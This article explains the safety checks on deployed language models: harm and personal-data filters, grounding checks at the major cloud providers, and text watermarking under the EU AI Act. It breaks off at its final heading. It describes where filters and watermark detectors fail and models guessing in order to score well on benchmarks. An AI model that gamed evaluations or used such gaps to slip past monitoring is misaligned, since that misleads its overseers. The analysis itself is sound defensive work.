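# Safety checks on the output of deployed language models, and why they miss false statements

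## What the checks are and what each one looks at

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a request. Companies use language models to answer customers, summarise records and draft letters, and they usually add a series of automatic and human checks, called the safety pipeline. Some inspect the customer's request before the model runs, and others inspect the answer before the customer gets it. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models (those whose makers sell access but keep the model private) come with some built-in safety mechanism, such as a content filter on input and output.

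Five checks make up the usual set. A watermark identifies the text as machine-written. A toxicity scan looks for hate, sexual content, violence and similar harms. Another scan looks for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and account numbers. The software steps in when a risk score crosses a cut-off, and people review some of the answers. Providers sell configurable versions of the automatic checks as "guardrails".

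The automatic checks in this set do not test whether an answer is true, and human reviewers can test this only if they have something to compare the answer with. A polite answer with a wrong number can therefore pass all five checks. Large providers sell tests that compare an answer with source documents, often as an option that a developer has to switch on.

### How a model comes to write something false

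A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It takes the text so far, including the customer's request, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a maximum length. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes this process.

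A language model picks each next word without checking a record of facts. Suppose a bank's chatbot has written "A checking account has". Both "no" and "a" are reasonable next words, because some banks offer free accounts and others charge for them. If the chatbot happens to pick "no", the finished sentence will read smoothly but may be wrong for this bank.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces models' false statements to their training. A model first learns by predicting the next word across huge amounts of text, in which statements are not labelled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a person's birthday can't be worked out that way, and a model with too little data on it may still produce a date. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation by Adam Kalai,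 one of the researchers, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

Later stages of training remove some of these errors. But most of the tests developers use to compare models count only right answers, so a guess is worth more than "I don't know". OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, its o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, while its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Both models are from 2025, so these figures are no guide to today's error rates, but they show that guessing can add many errors and very few right answers.

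People usually call such an error a "hallucination". OpenAI uses the word to mean a plausible but false statement. Engineers who give a model documents to work from also use it for a statement that those documents do not support, even if the statement is true.

### The bank's fee list

One common remedy is to put the relevant facts into the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the customer's question and adds them to the prompt. Typically, it converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for documents with similar numbers, according to Google Cloud's *Generative AI glossary*. The retrieved passages are the source documents, on which the answer is supposed to be based. They make a correct answer much more probable but don't guarantee one, because the model still writes by drawing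 one token after another.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, illustrates its source check with an imaginary bank's fee list in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. On the list, opening a checking account is free and keeping one costs $10 a month. Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot what a checking account costs. The software retrieves the list, and the chatbot replies: "Thanks for asking! A checking account with us has no fees."

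The reply makes one claim, a statement that can be true or false on its own, and the claim is false. The mistake is easy to make because the words "no fees" do appear in the list, but they refer to opening the account. A customer who relies on the answer will pay $120 a year for an account they thought was free.

### The answer's route to the customer

Pipelines differ in detail but run their steps in much the same order. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical pipeline.

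AWS first runs all of the configured input checks on the customer's question, in parallel to save time. If any check flags the question, the customer gets a message that the developer wrote in advance instead of the model's answer. A question about the price of a checking account triggers none of the checks.

The model then generates the reply. If the company uses a watermark, the software adds it at this point by using a secret key to adjust how it draws each token, so that the finished text carries a statistical pattern. Anyone with the key can later test a text for that pattern. The software adds the watermark whether or not the text is true, and the watermark doesn't block any text.

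The output checks come next, and most of them rely on a classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category and usually attaches a score. A toxicity classifier might return 0.97 for a threat and 0.01 for a recipe. Somebody must choose a threshold, the score at which the check acts. Depending on the product and the settings, the check can block the answer, mask part of it, flag it for the record or send it to a person. The chatbot's reply contains no insult, threat, name or account number, so its scores should all be low.

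Human review, where there is any, comes next. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends that, wherever possible, a person review outputs before anyone uses them. This mostly isn't possible for a chatbot that answers customers within seconds. The company can instead have people review the answers that the automatic checks flagged, or a sample of answers that customers have already received. No check flagged the reply about fees, so a reviewer would see it only if it were in the sample.

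So the customer gets it. In AWS's system an answer that passes the output checks goes back to the application without any modification.

### How often a check is right

Classifiers miss some bad items and flag some acceptable ones. Recall is the share of bad items that a check catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are bad.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests one such check, a model called Jev, in a pipeline built around a small language model. The test used 970 prompts, of which the source benchmarks label 720 harmful and 250 safe. The safe prompts include questions that only sound alarming, such as how best to choke an opponent in judo. Jev gave each prompt a probability of being harmful, and the pipeline blocked every prompt at 0.50 or above. It blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts, a recall of 97%. It also blocked 24 safe prompts,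 so 698 of its 722 blocks were correct, a precision of 97%.

The same model did worse on replies. In a different configuration, the researchers used Jev to review some of the replies before delivery, and it blocked 13. One of the researchers read all 13 and found harmful content in seven, a precision of 54%.

A stricter threshold lets fewer harmful prompts through but also blocks more legitimate ones.

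Both numbers also depend on what counts as "bad", which here meant harmful. A check with a recall of 97% for harmful requests could miss every false statement, and its published recall would still be 97%.

### What a check has in front of it

The output check in that study received only the model's answer, without the customer's question. Its instructions were to judge whether the text gave harmful, dangerous, illegal or unethical assistance, and they added that "a safe, harmless answer is NOT harmful". Nothing in those instructions would lead the check to flag the sentence "A checking account has no fees". The result for "A checking account costs $10 a month" should be much the same, since the two sentences are equally harmless. A different threshold wouldn't help, because telling which sentence is true requires a fee list that the check does not have.

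A classifier built on a large language model has some general knowledge, and with different instructions it might flag the claim that London is the capital of Japan. But that knowledge probably doesn't include what a particular bank charges for a particular account.

A grounding check compares an answer with its sources, so it needs more input than the other checks. The AWS version takes the source text, the customer's question and the answer. By default, the AWS filters for banned words, forbidden topics, harmful content and personal data skip any text that the developer has marked as a source. A developer can change this setting, but the filters then scan the source text only for the same things they look for everywhere else, and still don't compare it with the answer.

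Human reviewers can check an output with or without its source material. OpenAI's guide advises companies to give reviewers whatever they need to verify an output, such as easy access to the original notes when the output is a summary of them. A reviewer who has the fee list open will probably catch the chatbot's mistake in seconds. Without the list, the reviewer has only a friendly, plausible sentence to judge, as the classifier did.

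### True, supported and harmless

An answer can be true, supported or harmless, and these properties are easily confused. It is true if it matches the world, supported if the source documents back it up, and harmless, in the narrow sense used here, if it contains nothing the filters look for. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes the first two as factuality (correctness) and faithfulness (adherence to the input).

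Each property can occur without the other two. Suppose the chatbot adds the branch manager's real home address to its reply, because the address appeared in its training data. That statement is true, but the fee list does not support it and it is not harmless. Or suppose the search has retrieved a customer's complaint that falsely calls the manager a thief, and the chatbot repeats the accusation as fact. Now the statement has support in a source, and it is both false and harmful. The reply about the checking account is harmless in the filters' sense and nothing more. It is false, and the fee list contradicts it. (Whether an answer that costs somebody $120 a year is harmless in the ordinary sense is a fair question, but the filters do not test for that.)

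An answer can also be supported but false because the source is out of date. If the bank raised its fee to $12 last week and nobody updated the list, the list fully supports the answer "$10 a month", but the answer is wrong. A correct statement can also lack support, for instance if the chatbot adds that the account comes with a debit card and the list doesn't mention it. AWS's stricter setting lowers an answer's score for any information that the source does not state, including reasonable inferences.

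Toxicity scans and personal-data filters test for harmlessness. A grounding check tests whether the source documents support the output. That support is often good evidence of truth, but it is only as reliable as the documents. A watermark is unrelated to harmlessness, support or truth. The table lists the five usual checks in their ordinary form.

| Check | What it reads | What question it answers | What it does on a hit |
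|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The text, together with the secret key | Did a model with this watermark probably write the text? | Reports the text as probably machine-written; blocks nothing |
| Toxicity scan | The request or the answer | Does the text contain hate, sexual content, violence or similar harms? | Blocks or flags the text |
| Personal-data filter | The request or the answer | Does the text contain a name, address, account number or the like? | Masks the item or blocks the text |
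| Risk score with a threshold | A classifier's score for the text | Has the score reached the value that the developer chose? | Blocks or flags the text, or sends it to a person |
| Human review | The answer, plus whatever material the company supplies | Does the answer meet the standard that the company has given the reviewer? | The reviewer corrects, rejects or escalates the answer |

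## What the large providers offer and what is on by default

Suppose the bank builds its chatbot on one of the big commercial platforms and doesn't change any safety settings. None of the checks that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI describe as defaults will compare "A checking account with us has no fees" with the fee list. Microsoft and Amazon both sell a check that does this, but the developer has to set it up. Google offers a general-purpose filter that could do it with the right instructions.

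### What runs if the developer does nothing

Microsoft sells access to language models through its Foundry platform and applies a default policy to all the OpenAI models there except Whisper, which turns speech into text. For models that write text, the policy covers hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in both the prompt and the answer, with the threshold at medium severity. It also covers prompt attacks (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions) and protected material, such as song lyrics or published code that the model reproduces. When a check detects any of these, the software blocks the request and returns an error that names the category.

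That list does not include personal data or groundedness, Microsoft's word for whether source documents support an answer. An answer that gives away a customer's phone number would therefore also get through on the default settings. The only default filter that mentions deception applies to image generators. It checks prompts for requests for deceptive pictures of political candidates, but does not check the pictures themselves.

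Google provides fewer safeguards by default. Google Cloud's safety guide for the Gemini models lists the model's training and a fixed layer that blocks child sexual abuse material and copyrighted content. Google recommends these defaults for "workflows where no malicious input is expected", and warns in the same table that the model can hallucinate. A customer who asks the bank what an account costs has no malicious intent, so a developer could easily conclude that the defaults are enough, even though the model may give the wrong cost.

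On Amazon's platform, Bedrock, a guardrail is something the customer builds. AWS requires it to contain at least one filter, plus the message that people see when it blocks something. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an application attaches a guardrail to a model by giving the guardrail's ID and version when it calls the model. (An organisation can also enforce safeguards across several accounts, but somebody has to set that up too.)

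OpenAI recommends that developers use its Moderation API, a free service that scores text for unsafe content. Developers get these scores only if they call the API separately or request them along with the model's answer.

Defaults get more complicated with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other software, for instance to look up a customer's account. Microsoft (2025) introduced guardrails for agents at its Ignite conference, and they were still in preview (available before general release) in June 2026. An agent normally inherits its model's guardrail. If the developer assigns the agent its own guardrail, that replaces the model's completely, even where the new guardrail is weaker.

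A different rule applies to hosted agents, which customers package as their own programs for Microsoft to run. An agent's definition can include an optional setting called `rai_config`. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, an agent without this setting runs with no content safety guardrail. If the developer includes the setting but names no policy, the agent gets the default one.

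### What a developer can add

Amazon's menu is a good guide to what the industry means by a guardrail, because the customer picks everything on it. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists six kinds of filter:

- Content filters look for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, each with its own strength setting.
- Denied topics are subjects that the developer describes and wants the chatbot to avoid. AWS's example is a banking assistant that should stay away from illegal investment advice.
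- Word filters block exact words or phrases, such as profanity or the names of competitors.
- Sensitive information filters block or mask personal data, along with any pattern that the developer defines.
- Contextual grounding checks compare the answer with source text and with the customer's question.
- Automated Reasoning checks compare the answer with rules that the developer has written.

The content, topic, word and personal-data filters would normally let the reply about fees through. A developer could add "no fees" to the word list, but the word filter would then also block the true sentence "There are no fees for opening an account".

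Microsoft offers a similar set of optional checks. A developer can scan for personal data (in preview) and for instructions hidden in documents that the model reads, and can check groundedness. Each control specifies a risk, where to look for it, and what to do if it is found. For a plain model, controls can check the user's input and the final output. For an agent, they can also check the calls it makes to other software and the responses it gets back. A control can block the text or, for models only, just annotate it. Microsoft advises against a single default for all agents and offers a guided set-up that turns a developer's answers about the agent into a set of controls.

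Google's configurable filters cover categories such as sexual content, hate, harassment and dangerous content. The developer chooses a blocking threshold for each, and the filters apply to the model's responses, not the prompts. For personal data, Google offers a separate data loss prevention (DLP) scanning service, which can mask sensitive items before the text reaches the model or the answer reaches the user. A paid product, Model Armor, combines harm filters and sensitive-data protection with screening for prompt attacks, malware and unsafe links.

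### The optional checks that look at facts

AWS's grounding check would be the natural choice for the bank, since the fee list is already in the prompt. AWS also offers Automated Reasoning checks, which need no source document. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the software tests whether an answer follows the policy's logical rules. In one of AWS's examples, a shop's chatbot may recommend only products in stock. The bank could write a rule that every checking account costs $10 a month, and the check should then flag "no fees". But the bank would have to write that rule in advance and update it whenever the price changes.

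Microsoft's *Enforce Runtime Groundedness Detection* describes a groundedness check, which compares an answer with source documents. The developer's own code sends both to the service, which returns the passages that the documents don't support and can also return a corrected version. The developer then decides whether to use the correction, send the answer to a person or block it. Microsoft warns that organisations without this step have "no automated means to catch hallucinations before they reach end users". That is a little too strong, since a company could build its own check or buy one elsewhere, but Microsoft is clearly saying that its default filters don't do this check.

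Microsoft advertises groundedness detection on its Foundry Safety product page with no mention of a preview. According to the June 2026 documentation, however, the feature was in preview and worked in guardrails for models but not in guardrails for agents. A developer could still add it to a guardrail and assign that guardrail to an agent, but it would have no effect. The developer could instead call the service directly from the agent's code.

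That limit probably still held in late November. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) summarises the announcements from that month's Ignite conference and lists no change to groundedness. Under governance and safety, it lists new tools for managing agents and costs, and guardrails with custom rules in private preview. A custom rule might eventually let a developer build a source check into an agent's guardrail, but a private preview is open only to selected customers.

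Google's nearest equivalent is "Gemini as a filter". The application makes a second call to a small, cheap Gemini model to check whether the user's input or the main model's answer is safe under the company's own policies. Google lists hallucinations among the problems this can catch and says misses are "extremely rare", but gives no figure.

If the developer gives the second model the fee list and asks whether the list supports the answer, the call becomes a grounding check. Google's guide doesn't describe that set-up or list a dedicated tool for comparing an answer with a source, although another Google product may well offer one.

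OpenAI's guide for developers doesn't include a fact-checking tool either, but it suggests that applications return already validated material instead of newly written text where possible, which avoids much of the problem. An application could, for example, send a customer to the best-matching support article. The bank could show the customer its fee list. The software might still pick the wrong page, but it couldn't turn a $10 fee into no fee. OpenAI also recommends giving users an easy way to report problems and having a person monitor the reports, though this helps with a wrong price only if a customer notices it.

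### Two pipelines that promise factuality

Two research teams outside the large cloud providers have published fairly complete descriptions of their pipelines. Both descriptions mention factuality, but only one pipeline includes a check that compares an answer with anything else.

PLLuM is a family of 18 Polish-language models that a consortium of six institutions built with funding from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer called Guard, which all requests and answers pass through on their way between the user and the model. According to the paper, Guard enforces "safety, factuality, and legal compliance".

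Guard has a detector that replaces names, addresses, phone numbers and national ID numbers with placeholders. Three classifiers, trained on Polish text, check for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression, and a list of words and patterns catches slurs and known attack phrases. If an answer breaks a rule, Guard can send it back to the model for revision and then check the new version. When the application shows the answer as the model writes it, Guard checks one sentence at a time. It can't withdraw text the user has already read, so it stops the answer at the first violation and shows a refusal.

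No step in this description tests whether a statement is true. The revision step might remove a false claim by luck, but it runs only after another filter has fired. Kocoń and colleagues mention that medical misinformation could be added later by training another classifier, which suggests that Guard did not cover it. They tested the whole layer on 1,600 ethics items, 1,000 disallowed and 600 allowed, and Guard was right on 94% of them. That is a respectable result for a harm filter, but it does not justify using the word "factuality".

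The PLLuM team worked on factual accuracy outside Guard. When the models answer from retrieved documents, the prompt includes instructions to use only those documents, cite them, and say so if the answer isn't there. Guard does not check whether the models follow these instructions.

The researchers also used another language model to judge their models' answers against reference answers. PLLuM-8x7B-nc-chat matched or beat the reference on safety 99% of the time, the best result of the six models compared, but on factuality only 68% of the time. The judge agreed with human raters on factuality in about 78% of cases, so the 68% figure is rough, but the gap is wide enough to show that a very safe model can be much less reliable on facts.

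IBM's OneShield includes a fact check. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of small detectors that run in parallel, independently of the language model. Some classify text, for example as self-harm or hate. Another finds 13 types of personal data, and others compare text with a collection of documents. A policy manager receives all the results together and decides what to do. It can allow a person's name or mildly edgy language but block a sentence that combines a name with hate.

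One of the classifiers flags health advice that explicitly recommends what a person should do, whether or not the advice is sound. A company might reasonably want to hold back all such answers, but it can't use the classifier to identify the wrong ones.

The factuality detector combines the user's prompt and the model's answer into a search query and retrieves the most relevant passage from an outside collection of texts. A small language model then compares the answer with that passage and returns yes or no. To test the detector, DeLuca and colleagues wrote 20 questions of the type "Who is Apple's current CEO?" and collected answers for 100 large companies from Wikipedia. On these 2,000 items, it had an accuracy of 87.5%, a precision of 83.2% and a recall of 79.4%. The recall figure probably refers to false answers, in which case the detector missed about one in five of them.

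Those were short questions about well-documented companies. The chatbot would probably be a harder case, because the bank's fee list has two prices for the same account and the answer has to match the right one. The bank would also have to add the list to the collection, since a Wikipedia search is unlikely to find it.

IBM has run OneShield internally since late 2023, typically on thousands of requests a day. It has also used the detectors on InstructLab, an open-source project in which volunteers submit material for training language models. The detectors screened more than 1,200 submissions, and human reviewers confirmed potential violations in 8.25%. The project's code of conduct bans things like insults, harassment and sexualised language, so this figure doesn't show how well the factuality detector works in use.

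### The checks side by side

The table gives each provider's checks as its documentation describes them.

| Provider | Check | On by default? | Needs a source text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four harm categories, prompt attacks, protected material | Yes, for text models | No |
| Microsoft | Personal data | No; in preview | No |
| Microsoft | Groundedness | No; in preview, and not in agent guardrails (June 2026) | Yes |
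| AWS | Content, topic, word and personal-data filters | No; the customer chooses | No |
| AWS | Contextual grounding | No; the customer chooses | Yes |
| AWS | Automated Reasoning | No; the customer chooses | No, but needs written rules |
| Google Cloud | Child sexual abuse material and copyrighted content | Yes, and fixed | No |
| Google Cloud | Configurable harm filters | Listed separately from the defaults | No |
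| Google Cloud | DLP and Model Armor | No | No |
| Google Cloud | Second Gemini model as a filter | No | Only if the developer wants it to check an answer against one |
| OpenAI | Moderation API | No; free | No |
| PLLuM Guard | Harm classifiers, word lists, personal data | Part of the system | No |
| OneShield | Harm classifiers, personal data | Part of the system; a policy sets the action | No |
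| OneShield | Factuality | Part of the system; a policy sets the action | Yes |

The pattern in the last two columns has a practical cause. A provider can run a hate classifier on any customer's text, but it can run a grounding check only if it knows which document the answer should be based on. A chatbot that answers from its training alone has no such document, so switching the check on would achieve nothing.

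### How many customers switch them on

Documentation can show that a check exists and who has to enable it, but not how many customers enable it, which is what matters for whether false answers in real products get checked.

Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from 18 November 2026, announces a dashboard where a company's administrators can see which of its agents have the controls it requires. Microsoft argues that it is "no longer enough to define policies and trust each team to implement them", so missing controls are presumably a familiar problem, but the announcement gives no totals across customers.

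Companies can also use such policies to set minimum controls for their developers. Microsoft's examples are harmful-content filtering, protection against two kinds of prompt attack, and custom controls. They don't include groundedness checks, so an agent could meet a policy based on these examples without any check on its facts.

Fewer customers probably use source checks than harm filters, because the developer has to pass the source text along with each answer, choose a threshold and accept some delay. Using the checks through another company's software can add a further step. MuleSoft, which makes tools for connecting business applications, lets its customers send model traffic through Microsoft's checks. By default, it uses a version of Microsoft's service from September 2024, and a customer who wants groundedness detection has to replace that with a preview version.

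A bank or a hospital, however, has a strong incentive to make the effort, because a wrong answer can expose it to legal claims. Use may therefore differ a lot between industries. Microsoft charges for its content checks by use, so it presumably knows roughly how often customers call the groundedness check.

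## Watermarking: marking text as machine-written

The bank's developer has to set up a grounding check but may get a watermark automatically, because a provider can build one into the model so that every answer carries it. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to mark the text their systems generate. The mark helps people find out where a text came from, but not whether it is true.

### How a key steers the choice of words

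A language model often has several good options for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. Normally the software uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, it derives the choice from a secret key and the preceding few words, so anyone with the key can repeat the calculation later.

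Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a simple version of this, the green list. For each new token, the software goes through four steps:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, as usual.
2. The software combines the previous token with the key and turns them into a number. The number looks random, but the same token and key always produce the same one.
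3. A random number generator starts from that number and splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list might hold a quarter of all tokens.
4. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

The split between green and red words changes with every token. A word that is green after "account" may be red after "your", so no fixed set of words appears often enough for a reader to notice.

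Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens. It is easy to detect but damages the text. If "Obama" is red after "Barack", for example, the model has to write something else. A bonus for green tokens avoids this problem because it rarely changes the result when one token scores far higher than the others.

### Testing a text for the pattern

The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It recreates the green list for each token and counts the green tokens. Somebody who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens only by chance. If each list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, about a quarter of that person's tokens will be green, and watermarked text should contain noticeably more. The usual test is:

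z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and g is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. So gT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around that number. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds gT.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, each green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, and the detector counts 80 green tokens. Chance would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. The count is 30 higher, so z is about 4.9. About one unmarked text in two million would score this high.

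Detectors often use a threshold of 4, according to *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani, 2026). In the example, 75 green tokens would be enough to pass it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that threshold's false alarm rate at about 3 in 100,000, so a detector that checked a million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 30.

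The calculation also assumes that the tokens are independent, but repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name 40 times gets 40 green tokens from one chance assignment. The detector can avoid this by counting each repeated pair only once.

The test worked well on ordinary prose. It detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token continuations of news articles, using a green list of half the vocabulary and a threshold of 4. In most of the texts it missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing something it had memorised.

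### The tournament in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the bonus with a knockout tournament. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to get a starting number, which it uses to produce several sets of scores. Each set gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.

For a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. It pairs them at random, and the candidate in each pair with the higher score in the first set wins, with ties broken at random. The four winners meet in a second round, which uses the second set of scores, and the last two meet in a third. The winner becomes the next token.

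A detector with the key recalculates the scores of every token in a text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text, because tokens that score 1 are more likely to be chosen during watermarking.

The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates for every token. The software can instead calculate directly how each round changes the probabilities. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, give the formula for one round:

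new probability = p × (1 + s − q)

Here p is the token's probability before the round, s is its score of 0 or 1, and q is the total probability of the tokens that score 1. Suppose the bank's chatbot has written "Thanks for", and the next token is "asking" with probability 0.5, "your" with probability 0.3, or "getting" with probability 0.2. If "asking" scores 0 and the other two score 1, then q is 0.5. The probability of "asking" drops to 0.25, while "your" rises to 0.45 and "getting" to 0.30. With another key, "asking" might score 1 and become more likely. Averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps its original probability.

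Dathathri and colleagues tested whether the watermark made the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot worse. They sent a random share of live queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The answers did not differ significantly in any of the five qualities rated, including correctness.

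This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers worse, but it doesn't show that the answers were right. A customer who is wrongly told that an account is free may well give the answer a thumbs-up.

The main drawback is that responses to the same prompt become somewhat more alike. In a speed test on a small model, the tournament added only 0.57% to the time per token.

Google ran those tests on its own product. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the published version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download. On prose, the watermark changed quality no more than a different random starting number did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's.

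### Why a mark needs freedom of word choice

The watermark has no effect on a token with a probability of 1, because q in the formula then equals that token's own score and the bracket comes to 1. A token with a probability of 0.99 that loses to every alternative still has a probability of 0.98 after the round. Researchers call the amount of choice in the model's probabilities "entropy", and a text with low entropy can carry only a faint watermark.

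Anthropic says that its watermark is "sparser on factual passages" because they leave less choice of words. In its example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached the word *Principia*. Only "Mathematica" can come next, so that word cannot carry the watermark. Sums and most computer code allow equally little choice. When a person asks Claude to correct just the grammar of a letter, the watermark can appear only in the few words that Claude changes.

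The names and figures in an answer, which most need checking, usually carry the least of the watermark, unless the model is unsure of a figure. In the bank's case, the watermark may determine whether "no" or "a" follows "A checking account has". The published method uses only probabilities, so it can't distinguish a harmless choice, such as "grey" or "overcast", from one that decides whether the customer gets the right price. It shouldn't change how often the wrong word appears overall, because its effect averages out across keys.

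Watermarks are much harder to detect in translations and summaries, where the source fixes the content and only the wording is free. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, applied the green-list watermark to English translations of German sentences and to short summaries of news articles. When tested against human-written texts, the detector had a recall of only 37% on the translations and 30% on the summaries. Its precision on the translations was 57%, so more than four in ten of the translations it flagged were human-written.

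Le and colleagues' own method, SeqMark, marks whole sentences instead of single tokens. It generates several good versions of a sentence, uses a key to sort them into permitted and forbidden groups by small differences in meaning, and outputs a permitted one. Recall rose to 77% for translations and 100% for summaries, with precision of 77% and 81% respectively. Translation quality fell slightly. Generating several versions of every sentence presumably also costs more, which may matter to a company that answers millions of customers.

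An answer based on a fee list is probably harder to watermark than a summary. According to Le and colleagues, factual questions have fewer acceptable answers than translation tasks, so even a sentence-level method has fewer options. Nemecek and colleagues found that detection of SynthID-Text was close to chance on code, which is similarly constrained.

Developers can further reduce the choice of tokens by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random each draw is. At a low temperature, the model picks its most likely token nearly every time. This is attractive for a chatbot that quotes prices, but it leaves fewer token choices for the watermark to influence.

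### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *EU AI Act* (2026), providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply.

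The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, whereas the authorities will assess other companies' methods individually. The Commission counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 on 18 November. Of these 266, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

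For most formats, the European Commission's Code calls for both a watermark and a signed note in the file's metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Very short text is exempt. Text of more than 200 tokens needs a watermark, although under the Code its detection may be less reliable than for very long text.

Signatories must also provide a detector for their marks, and regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers get free, unlimited use of it. For plain text, a company may restrict the detector to such experts for now, because uncertain results could mislead the public. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors interoperable, for instance through a shared service or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

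The Code defines "reliable" narrowly, as how accurately a system identifies the origin of content, and the other three requirements don't concern truth either. A provider could therefore comply fully even if its model regularly gave wrong prices. The AI Act separately requires some published text to be labelled as AI-generated, with an exception for text under human review and editorial control.

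Lawmakers had good reason to add the words "technically feasible". Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) point out in *Watermarking* that ordinary edits weaken the statistical evidence of a watermark and that unmarked human writing can resemble machine output.

### Which companies mark their text

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text in Claude. It started with the models released after 2 August and has since added older ones. The early December version of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all the Claude models in its table, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. Almost all of them also watermark their text when customers use them through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the developer changes the temperature or similar settings.

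If the bank builds its chatbot on a current Claude model, the answers will therefore carry a watermark whatever the developer does. But the bank may not be able to test for it, because Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and similar groups, plus selected companies that need to check their own output.

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. OpenAI built a text watermark but decided against releasing it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the reasons it gave in 2024 included how easily people could remove the mark, the number of false alarms at large scale, and the burden on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write. Information Age, an Australian technology news site, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had told users it planned to extend its marks to text, but had not given a date or a method. OpenAI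 has also signed the Code, which commits it to marking text.

Outsiders can't easily check whether text has a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports an attempt to find one in Claude's output without the key. In the final version of the test, Claude wrote a phrase, then a 40-digit number, then one of four fruits. The numbers differed only in their last digit. If a watermark uses the key and the preceding tokens to steer the choice of fruit, a given last digit should favor the same fruit whatever phrase comes first.

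Claude Fable 5.1 showed such a shift in September, while two models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked did not. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered around certain digits, which alone could have produced a pattern. The result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. By November, Anthropic listed the other two models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as marked. Sonnet 5 now showed nearly the same pattern as Fable on the same prompts, with no refusals, but Haiku 4.5 still showed no shift.

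The change in Sonnet 5 is the strongest part of this evidence, because a natural preference for certain fruits is unlikely to have emerged between September and November. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation, but that only Anthropic's detector can show whether a particular response has one.

Privacy claims are even harder to verify. Anthropic states that its mark contains nothing that identifies a user. Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could trace texts to customers by giving each one a different key, and that no outside test would reveal this. They have no evidence that any company does this, but argue that independent auditors should be able to check.

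### What a detected mark shows

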